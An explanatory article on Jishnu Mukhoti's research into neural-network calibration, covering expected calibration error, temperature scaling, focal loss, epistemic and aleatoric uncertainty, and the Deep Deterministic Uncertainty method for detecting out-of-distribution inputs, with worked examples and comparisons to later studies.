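# Jishnu Mukhoti's research on calibration, uncertainty and distribution shift

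## What calibration, uncertainty and distribution shift mean, and what Mukhoti has worked on

Jishnu Mukhoti is a machine-learning researcher who took his doctorate at Oxford and studies the reliability of neural networks, especially image classifiers. Such a network can be accurate on average and still give a wrong answer with 99% confidence. It can also be 99% confident about a picture unlike anything in its training data. Puneet Dokania (2023), one of Mukhoti's doctoral supervisors, illustrated both failures with a classifier of cats and dogs in a conference tutorial, *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. In most of his work, Mukhoti tries to measure or reduce these failures.

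### Calibration

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. Calibration is agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right: of all the answers that a well-calibrated network gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

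$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 of them at 95% confidence and 40 at 70%. If 51 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that bin is 85% and the gap is 10 points. If 28 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 70% and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6%. Lower is better, but a network can have a low ECE without being accurate. For example, one that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, with 10% confidence each time, has an ECE close to zero.

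Overconfidence became a prominent problem as networks grew. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, an old 5-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In further experiments, deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with weaker penalties on large weights, although Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

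They also popularised a simple fix called temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a single number *T* before the softmax, with *T* chosen on held-out data. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

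Temperature scaling applies one number, *T*, to all predictions, so correcting one group can miscalibrate another. In the example above, if the task has just two classes, *T* = 1.7 lowers the 95% group's confidence to 85%, which is its true accuracy. But it also lowers the 70% group, which needed no correction, to 62%, and the ECE falls only to about 3%. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that temperature scaling also lowers confidence in correct answers. They add a more serious limitation from earlier research, that the correction does not hold when the data change.

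### Distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that is trained in San Francisco and then has to drive through a Boston winter, in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Engineers can prepare for snow if they expect it, but shifts that nobody anticipated are harder to handle.

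An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, for instance an image of a class the network has never seen. A softmax classifier handles such inputs poorly because its probabilities must sum to one over the known classes. Rudner and Toner imagine a system that reads handwritten zip codes and is given a page with a squashed bug on it. The system has to divide its probability among the ten digits because it has no "none of the above" option. Adding that option does not solve the problem, because developers rarely have examples of everything it would need to cover.

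Researchers therefore build detectors that score how unusual each input is. They commonly grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. For example, five OOD images and five familiar ones form 25 pairs, and a detector that gives the OOD image the higher score in 23 of them has an AUROC of 92%. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are, so when nearly all inputs are familiar, most of the alarms from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false.

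### Two kinds of uncertainty

A blurred digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is hard for a network to classify, however many digits it has trained on. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A sharper camera might remove it, but more training examples would not. A photograph of a shoe poses a different problem for the same network, which has trained only on digits. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more data can reduce it.

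The difference matters when choosing which images to pay experts to label. Images with high epistemic uncertainty are the better choice, because the network learns little from labels for images too blurred to identify. The difference also matters when detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a detector should not flag inputs that are ambiguous but familiar.

The common yardstick for both kinds is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is low when one class dominates and high when several are about equally likely; applied to one network's output it is called softmax entropy. A deep ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same task, allows a further step. Take the members' predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for one input and average them. Then

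$$H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Bigr) = I + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which represents total uncertainty. The last term is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions and represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information, $I$, grows with the disagreement between members and represents the epistemic part.

An ensemble of two networks illustrates this. Given the blurred digit, each network assigns 50% to "4" and 50% to "9". Their average is also 50–50, with an entropy of one bit. Each network's own entropy is one bit too, so the mutual information is zero. Given the shoe, one network is certain of "4" and the other is certain of "9". The average is again 50–50, but each network's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is one bit. The averaged prediction is the same for both images, so it isn't enough to tell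 them apart.

A weakness of this split is that it treats agreement between members as knowledge. If they all give the same wrong answer for the shoe, the formula returns zero epistemic uncertainty. For a single network with fixed weights, the mutual information is always zero, and Mukhoti's first papers at Oxford deal with a way around this that needs little compute.

### The 2018 studies of Bayesian deep learning

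Mukhoti studied computer science at Jadavpur University in Kolkata and worked as a software engineer at Amazon before he came to Oxford in 2017 for a master's degree. His supervisor was Yarin Gal, who had proposed Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) with Zoubin Ghahramani as a practical form of Bayesian deep learning. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it. Dropout switches off random units during training. MC dropout keeps switching them off after training and runs the same input through the network several times. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty, so one trained network works like an ensemble.

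By 2018 several newer methods had reported better results than this baseline. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) found that the comparison had been uneven, because the newer methods had been trained until they stopped improving, while the published dropout results came from only 40 passes through the data. They retrained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes on nine standard regression datasets. The typical prediction error fell from 1.11 to 0.70 on the yacht hydrodynamics dataset and from 1.66 to 1.08 on the building energy efficiency dataset. A search for better settings reduced the energy efficiency error to 0.54, which equalled the result of one of the newer methods.

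The paper's summary slightly overstates the results in its tables. In the summary, dropout outperforms three of its four rivals and comes a close second to the fourth, but in the tables one of those three, VMG, has lower error on the Boston housing and protein datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues also took the rivals' results from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods. The paper is still right that much of the apparent progress came from undertrained baselines.

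In the companion study, *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) asked how to grade a model's uncertainty when nobody knows the correct amount. The model's task was to label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They reasoned that a model should be accurate where it is certain, which implies that it should be uncertain where it is wrong. They cut each image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, called a patch accurate if more than half its pixels had the right label, and called it uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeded the validation-set mean. Counting the patches gives three measures: how often certain patches are accurate, how often inaccurate patches are uncertain, and the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, which they call PAvPU.

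They tested an ordinary network and two dropout versions on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. One version used concrete dropout, in which the network learns its own dropout rates.

| Network | Uncertainty measure | Certain patches that are accurate | Inaccurate patches that are uncertain | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 95.3% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| MC dropout | Entropy | 98.7% | 89.6% | 78.6% |
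| Concrete dropout | Entropy | 99.1% | 91.4% | 80.3% |
| MC dropout | Mutual information | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.7% |
| Concrete dropout | Mutual information | 96.7% | 70.7% | 85.3% |

The ordinary network was certain on 29% of the patches it got wrong, against about 10% for MC dropout. Yet their ECEs after temperature scaling were similar, at 1.8% for the ordinary network and 1.6% for MC dropout, with Concrete dropout at 1.7%. Networks with nearly equal calibration can therefore differ considerably in how well their uncertainty identifies their mistakes.

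Mukhoti and Gal attribute the gain to epistemic uncertainty, which softmax entropy misses. But in their results, dropout networks using mutual information, which is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, flagged no more of their mistakes than the ordinary network did. Averaging over several passes may account for some of the gain. The training and test images also came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would behave on unfamiliar kinds of streets.

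*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) followed Mukhoti and Gal in placing dropout layers late in the network, then compared MC dropout with ensembles. Ensembles gave consistently more reliable uncertainty estimates but required training several networks. In much of his later work on uncertainty, Mukhoti tries to get equally reliable estimates with less computation.

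### The doctorate and the main papers

After his master's degree, Mukhoti spent a year as a research intern at FiveAI, a self-driving car company, where he worked on calibration. He did his doctorate under Philip Torr, Gal and Dokania from October 2019 to July 2024. His thesis is listed in his CV as *Methods to Safely Scale Modern Neural Networks*.

The 2020 paper on focal loss grew out of the FiveAI project. It replaces the usual training objective with focal loss, which puts less weight on examples the network already classifies confidently. Mukhoti and Viveka Kulharia are joint first authors, and a coin flip decided the order of their names.

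In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues presented a method that estimates both kinds of uncertainty from one network in a single pass. Mukhoti and Andreas Kirsch contributed equally to the paper, which appeared as a preprint in February 2021 and at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2023. Kirsch was also the first author of a related 2021 workshop paper on the pitfalls of using entropy to detect OOD inputs. Later in 2021, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* applied the method to pixel labelling and evaluated it with the three measures from 2018.

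Two internships at Meta led to two more papers. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers a benchmark of generated OOD images. *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning*, posted in December 2022, is somewhat different from the other papers. It trains a model to match image patches with text, so that the model can label objects without pixel-level annotations for the task.

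The last main paper, *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023), studies how further training on a narrow task makes a large pretrained model worse at recognising things it could recognise before. It proposes a method called LDIFS to limit this effect. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Mukhoti's undated CV lists him as AI lead on the founding team of Finster AI in London from January 2024 to the present, designing AI agents for financial decisions.

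### Why uncertainty matters for AI safety

Rudner and Toner treat uncertainty estimation as part of AI safety because a system that signals when it is likely to fail could be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. A car could sound an alarm in a scene it cannot handle, and a diagnostic system could pass an uncertain scan to a doctor. In the first death involving an assisted-driving system, a low-level component failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. If the system had detected its uncertainty at that point, it could have handed control to the driver.

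That argument depends on the estimate being right when conditions are new, and no current method guarantees this. According to Rudner and Toner, existing mathematical guarantees rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as that there is no distribution shift. Researchers must therefore rely on careful empirical tests, which cannot cover every situation in which a system will be used. Displaying a system's confidence could even make matters worse if people trust it too much.

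Safety in this sense is about models whose wrong outputs can hurt people. It differs from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend; a well-calibrated model could still serve a harmful goal. Mukhoti's papers focus on reliability and give autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as reasons for needing good uncertainty estimates. The 2018 segmentation study describes knowing whether a model is guessing at random as essential, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 research agenda. Mukhoti appears to have made no public statement on advanced AI, misalignment or the risk of human extinction, and his research on calibration is not evidence of a view on any of them.

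## Training classifiers to be less overconfident with focal loss

Image classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. In their 2020 paper, Mukhoti and colleagues attribute much of modern networks' overconfidence to this loss and propose focal loss instead. Most of the networks they trained with focal loss were far better calibrated straight after training. Later researchers dispute how much of that advantage remains after temperature scaling.

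### Why cross-entropy leads to overconfidence

A network classifies an image correctly when the right class has the highest probability, say 60%. Cross-entropy is still 0.51 at that point and reaches zero only at *p* = 1, which no finite weights can produce. Training therefore keeps raising the network's confidence in answers that are already right. It can do this by enlarging the weights, which enlarges the raw scores and makes the softmax probabilities more extreme.

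Larger weights do no harm on the training images, but they also raise the network's confidence on test images it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues had already linked miscalibration to overfitting of the cross-entropy loss. To see how this happens, Mukhoti and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They trained it for 350 epochs, or passes through the data, and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150. From then on, the average test loss and the ECE both rose. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the rise in loss came entirely from misclassified images, as the network grew more confident in its mistakes.

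Stopping training early improves calibration but lowers accuracy. The cross-entropy network was best calibrated on held-out data at epoch 151. Its test ECE was then 1.69%, compared with 4.35% at the end of training, but its error rate was 7.34% instead of 4.95%.

### How focal loss works

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues invented focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where easy background regions far outnumber the objects. It multiplies cross-entropy by a weight that shrinks as the network becomes confident in the right answer:

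$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. The effect on training depends on the gradient, which determines how far each image moves the weights. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the focal-loss gradient for the last layer is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

With γ = 3, *g* is about 1.29 at *p* = 0.1, falls to 1 near *p* = 0.25, and is about 0.004 at *p* = 0.9. An image that the network gets badly wrong therefore affects the weights about 29% more than under cross-entropy, while one it already classifies confidently has almost no effect. This matches the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, then became smaller between epochs 150 and 250.

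Mukhoti and colleagues used a much simpler model to show that larger weights make a classifier more confident. They trained a classifier with only two weights on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Cross-entropy and focal loss produced the same decision boundary, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights. Nearly all the mistakes made by the classifier trained with cross-entropy had a confidence above 90%, while the one trained with focal loss made the same kind of mistakes with much lower confidence.

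The paper also offers an explanation in terms of entropy. For γ of at least 1,

$$L_{\text{focal}} \geq \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p) - \gamma H(\hat p)$$

Here $q$ is the label distribution, $\hat p$ is the network's prediction, KL measures how far apart they are, and $H$ is entropy. Minimising focal loss pushes down an upper bound on the right-hand side, which is low when the prediction is close to the label and spread out. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because ordinary labels are one-hot (they put all the probability on one class). Then only the correct class's share of the entropy, −*p* log *p*, enters the bound, and focal loss is still lowest at *p* = 1, as the paper acknowledges. A network able to fit every training label perfectly would end at full confidence under either loss, although focal loss would make the last part of its approach very slow.

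Mukhoti and colleagues recommend setting γ with a schedule called FLSD-53, which uses γ = 5 for an image while its *p* is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. The schedule is meant to push harder on the images that the network fits worst. Using 5 instead of 3 has only a slight effect. It raises *g* from 1.29 to 1.35 at *p* = 0.1, but lowers *g* when *p* is between about 0.13 and 0.2. A fixed γ of 3 did nearly as well in most of their tests.

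### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the losses on 11 combinations of dataset and network. They trained four image networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They also trained two text classifiers, one to sort news posts by topic (20 Newsgroups) and one to label film reviews as positive or negative (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST). The table gives the ECE for some of these combinations, with the temperature chosen to minimise ECE on held-out data.

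| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy, unscaled | FLSD-53, unscaled | Cross-entropy, scaled | FLSD-53, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 4.50% | 3.42% | 2.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.05% | 8.56% | 4.43% | 4.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35% | 1.55% | 1.35% | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.41% | 1.87% | 1.09% | 1.07% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32% | 1.76% | 5.48% | 1.76% |
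| 20 Newsgroups, CNN | 17.92% | 6.92% | 2.39% | 2.19% |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 7.37% | 9.19% | 2.62% | 1.83% |

The results without temperature scaling overstate the practical benefit of focal loss, since scaling takes so little compute that few people who care about calibration would skip it. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, focal loss reduces ECE from 17.52% to 4.50% before scaling, but only from 3.42% to 2.00% when both networks are scaled. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, scaling nearly eliminates the gap. FLSD-53 still had the lower ECE after scaling in all 11 comparisons, and its largest increase in error was only 1.3 percentage points, on 20 Newsgroups.

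Networks with similar ECEs can also differ in how often they are highly confident and how often those confident predictions are right. Temperature scaling the cross-entropy ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 required a temperature of 2.8, which lowered its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, its confidence was above 99% on only 11.5% of the test images, and it was right on 97.4% of those. The focal-loss network's confidence was above 99% on 31.1% of the images, and it was right on 99.7% of those.

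On SST, FLSD-53 had a higher ECE than cross-entropy before temperature scaling, and focal loss with a fixed γ of 3 did much worse, at 16.05%. The best temperatures for these two networks were 0.7 and 0.5. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the probabilities, so the networks had been underconfident.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Because temperature scaling is known to fail under distribution shift, Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether focal loss helps under such shift. They used the softmax entropy of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, to detect images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. With ResNet-110, the AUROC was 61.7% for cross-entropy and 90.8% for FLSD-53. With Wide-ResNet, cross-entropy already reached 96.8%, and FLSD-53 added only 1.5 points. The large gain on ResNet-110 therefore reflects an unusually poor cross-entropy result.

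The gain was not specific to focal loss. On the same ResNet-110, Brier loss, the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label, reached 94.8% and beat FLSD-53. Focal loss with a fixed γ of 3 did better than both, at 96.7%. When the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy added noise, FLSD-53 beat cross-entropy by 6 to 8 points on both networks, but beat Brier loss by only 1 to 2 points. These experiments measured detection, not calibration, on the shifted data, and they relied on softmax entropy, which Mukhoti's next project found unreliable for this purpose.

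### Focal loss does not reward true probabilities

A loss is strictly proper if predicting the true probabilities is the only way to minimise it on average. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not for any γ above 0, as Mukhoti and colleagues had conceded in a footnote. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, give an example with 100 identical inputs, of which 80 are positive and 20 negative. The best prediction for the positive class is 0.8 under cross-entropy but about 0.62 under focal loss with γ = 2, which still favours the right class but understates its probability.

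Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived an exact correction using the same function *g* as the gradient. It divides each output probability by its value of *g*, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, *g* is 0.37 for the output of 0.62 and 0.84 for the output of 0.38. Dividing gives 1.68 and 0.45, and rescaling turns the 1.68 into 0.79, which differs from 0.8 only because of rounding.

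They also found that a model that minimizes focal loss is underconfident whenever its top probability is between one half and one. With two classes, this covers every input except ties and certainties, which is consistent with the underconfidence on SST, a two-class dataset. With many classes and a low top probability, the model can instead be overconfident.

The theory describes a network that has learned the optimal prediction, so it is compatible with the good results on images. Real networks overfit and are overconfident on new data, which the underconfidence caused by focal loss can cancel. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found evidence of this on CIFAR-10, where networks that were more likely to overfit gained more from focal loss. The best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one, and it rose to 3 when the 110-layer network had only a tenth of the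 data. Cross-entropy did better on most of 30 further datasets.

Komisarenko and Kull showed that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed step that raises confidence. For common values of γ, that step resembles temperature scaling with *T* between 0.4 and 0.5. Cross-entropy networks typically need a *T* of 2 to 2.5 to correct their overconfidence on new data. The two temperatures multiply to about 1, so the effects roughly cancel, which would explain why focal-loss networks need little further scaling. The cancellation is approximate at best, since FLSD-53 networks in their own experiments still needed a *T* of 1.27 on CIFAR-100 and 1.40 on CIFAR-10.

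If focal loss works by offsetting one bias with another, no single value of γ can be right for every dataset. Mukhoti and colleagues presented FLSD-53 as a way to avoid tuning γ on held-out data. The results on SST suggest that users still need held-out data, at least to check the outcome.

### Does it help once scaling is allowed?

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that discouraging confidence during training reduces the benefit of correcting it afterward. They tested focal loss, a penalty on large raw scores, and label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. All three greatly reduced ECE before scaling. After scaling, however, cross-entropy had a lower ECE than focal loss on all four datasets.

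Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost information. Under cross-entropy, images that a network learned early in training get much higher raw scores than those it learned late, so the scores indicate which images are hard. The other methods bring the scores closer together, and a single temperature cannot restore the differences. They then tried the opposite of focal loss, −(1+*p*)^γ log *p*, which gives more weight to confident examples. It made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

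Their comparison somewhat disadvantages focal loss because they chose γ to give the lowest ECE before scaling. On 20 Newsgroups, this led them to use γ = 5, and accuracy fell from 73% to 59%. Of the values they tried on that dataset, γ = 1 gave the best result after scaling. Komisarenko and Kull provide a useful third set of results, since they closely followed the 2020 training recipe and averaged over five runs. The table shows ECE after temperature scaling in the three studies.

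| Study | Network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, focal | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1.35% | 0.95% | 3.42% | 2.00% |
| Komisarenko and Kull | ResNet-50 | 1.03% | 1.30% | 3.01% | 1.89% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 0.95% | 1.39% | 1.35% | 2.14% |

The repeat reproduced the CIFAR-100 advantage with ResNet-50 but not the CIFAR-10 advantage. Komisarenko and Kull also found a larger advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, 2.06% against 5.57%. Focal loss is therefore a good choice when nobody can correct the network after training. When temperature scaling is possible, the value of focal loss depends on the network and the dataset, and cross-entropy with temperature scaling is hard to beat on easier tasks.

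Low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that most confidence-estimation methods make misclassified inputs harder to detect.

### Successors and later use

The most direct successor is dual focal loss, which Tao, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration*, designed to reduce underconfidence. Ordinary focal loss depends only on *p*, so it cannot tell whether the remaining probability is spread thinly or concentrated on one rival. Dual focal loss adds $p_j$, the highest probability below that of the correct class:

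$$L_{\text{dual}} = -(1-p+p_j)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability *p* of 0.5, and γ is 3. Focal loss is 0.09 however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Dual focal loss is also 0.09 if the other classes have 0.01 each, but it rises to 0.67 if one of them has 0.49, so training widens the gap between that class and the correct one. Tao and colleagues proved that dual focal loss shrinks the range in which the optimum is underconfident, and they reported state-of-the-art calibration on several datasets.

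Komisarenko and Kull used FLSD-53 as a baseline and also built their own method from focal loss. It applies the confidence-raising step together with temperature scaling to a trained network, even one trained with a different loss. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the ECE of a cross-entropy network from 3.01% to 2.13%.

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, propose a different explanation of why focal loss works. They argue that it reduces the curvature of the loss surface, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and they conjecture that low curvature is linked to good calibration. One of their derivations multiplies the curvature by (1−*p*)^γ, treating that factor as a constant. The full second derivative at the same point gives the factor *g* instead, so focal loss flattens the surface only for examples above the threshold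 in *p* and slightly sharpens it for the rest.

All these losses act during training, which is a practical drawback. *h-calibration* (2025) criticises training-time methods in general because they require retraining and lack guarantees tied directly to calibration measures. Retraining is especially expensive for large language models, and their calibration problem also has a different origin. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), pretrained models generally give well-calibrated probabilities for the next token, but the later training that turns them into assistants worsens their calibration. Several research groups have therefore turned to asking models to state their confidence in words.

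Mukhoti and colleagues tried focal loss on one text-generation task, English-to-German translation. With γ = 1, it lowered the ECE from 10.16% to 1.69%, compared with 2.59% for cross-entropy after scaling. Translation quality hardly changed, with a BLEU score of 26.39 against 26.31. Some later work on language models only cites the paper. For example, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) lists it as a reference but studies label smoothing.

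Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested focal loss on a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions, then measured its confidence on 600 multiple-choice items. They took their focal loss from ForTIFAI, a method for preventing models from degrading when they train on generated text, and cited Mukhoti and colleagues on how focal loss affects calibration.

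The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one was 74.2% with focal loss and 70.4% with ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. This is some evidence against the worry that focal loss erases the difference between easy and hard cases, although it comes from one small model and three runs. Focal loss also made the model underconfident. With the temperature set before the first round, its ECE was 14.7%, compared with 9.0% for ordinary training. Choosing a new temperature without labels reduced it to 9.4%, so most of the underconfidence was correctable, but the final ECE was no better than with ordinary training.

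## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's internal features

Focal loss changes a classifier's confidence, but the softmax output is still the only sign that an image is unfamiliar. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) adds a second sign from the network's feature space, the internal representations it computes from its inputs. DDU treats an image as unfamiliar if few training images had similar features, however confident the softmax output is. In the original experiments, DDU used one network and detected unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble of five. Later benchmark results on other tasks were much less favourable.

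### The trouble with entropy

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti and colleagues show why a single network's softmax entropy can mislead, using the formula that splits an ensemble's total uncertainty into its members' average entropy and their disagreement. Suppose an ensemble trained on digits has one bit of total uncertainty about each of two images, a blurred digit and a photograph of a shoe. Disagreement accounts for 0.1 bits for the digit and 0.8 for the shoe, which leaves an average entropy of 0.9 bits for the digit and 0.2 for the shoe. At least one member must therefore have lower entropy on the shoe than on the digit. Someone who had trained only that network and relied on its entropy would wrongly judge the shoe to be more familiar than the digit. The proof guarantees only one such member, so it doesn't show that most networks behave this way.

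Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction often detects unfamiliar images well, even though ambiguous images raise it too. Standard datasets contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy nearly always means that an image is unfamiliar.

### How DDU works

DDU starts with a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input. The network trains with ordinary cross-entropy and spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. After training, one more pass through the training images collects their features from the last convolutional layer. For each class *c*, DDU computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of these features, and the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training images. The density of a new image's features *z* is then

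$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Low density means high epistemic uncertainty. A simple threshold is the density that 99% of training images exceed. An image below it counts as OOD, and the user should ignore the softmax output. For an image above it, softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and separates clear images from ambiguous ones. Temperature scaling can still correct the softmax probabilities because it doesn't change the density.

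An example with one feature shows how the two measures work together. It has two equally common classes, with feature values centred on −2 for one and 2 for the other and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The classifier has learned the exact class probabilities.

| Feature | Log density | Probability of the class at 2 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.6 | 99.97% | Familiar and clear |
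| 0 | −2.9 | 50% | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 10 | −33.6 | Almost exactly 100% | Unfamiliar |

The 99% threshold here is a log density of about −4.3, so only the feature at 10 falls below it. The classifier gives its predicted class an even higher probability at 10 than at 2, because 10 is further from the boundary between the classes.

### Feature collapse

Feature density can identify an unfamiliar image only if the network gives that image unusual features. A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so it may discard other information and map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse, and fitting a density model afterwards can't undo it.

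The remedy, which DDU takes from earlier methods, is to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \leq d\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \leq K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound stops different images from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper bound stops small changes in an image from causing large changes in its features. Residual blocks can satisfy both. If the part that a block adds to its input multiplies distances by at most *k*, the whole block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − *k* and 1 + *k*. With *k* = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart end up between 5 and 15 apart.

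This argument gives no lower bound once *k* reaches 1. In the preprint's experiments on handwritten digits, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a spectral normalisation coefficient of 3. At that setting, spectral normalisation may make collapse less likely but cannot rule it out. They also changed the network's shortcut path to average all four pixels of each 2 × 2 patch when shrinking images, whereas a standard ResNet keeps only the top-left pixel.

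In their ablation, a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN's house numbers achieved an AUROC of 94.44% with softmax entropy, 96.08% with feature density alone, and 97.86% with feature density and spectral normalisation. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, spectral normalisation added less than half a point, so most of the gain came from using feature density.

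### Why DDU keeps the softmax layer

The Gaussians could also classify images, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a mixture with one Gaussian per class cannot in general be the best model for both classification and detecting unfamiliar inputs, because classification depends on the probability of each class given the features, while detection depends on how common the features are overall.

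The conflict is easy to see if 10% of the labels in the one-feature example are wrong. The features have not changed, so Gaussians centred on −2 and 2 still describe their density perfectly. But when used as a classifier, these Gaussians give the class at 2 a probability of 99.97% for a feature of 2, although only 90% of such examples have that label. A softmax layer trained on the same data would give about 88%.

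DDU fits each Gaussian to the examples with the corresponding label, so when 10% of the labels are wrong, the centres move to −1.6 and 1.6 and the standard deviation grows to about 1.6. This is no longer the best density model, but it still gives a log density of about −16.5 at 10, compared with −2.0 at 2.

### What DDU simplifies

DDU combines parts of three earlier methods. DUQ, which DDU co-author Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the softmax layer with a centre for each class and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest centre. It prevents collapse by penalising the network's gradients, which is slow. SNGP, also from 2020, uses spectral normalisation and replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both require a different training procedure with extra settings to tune.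 DUQ also gives much the same score to an ambiguous image halfway between two centres as to an image far from all of them.

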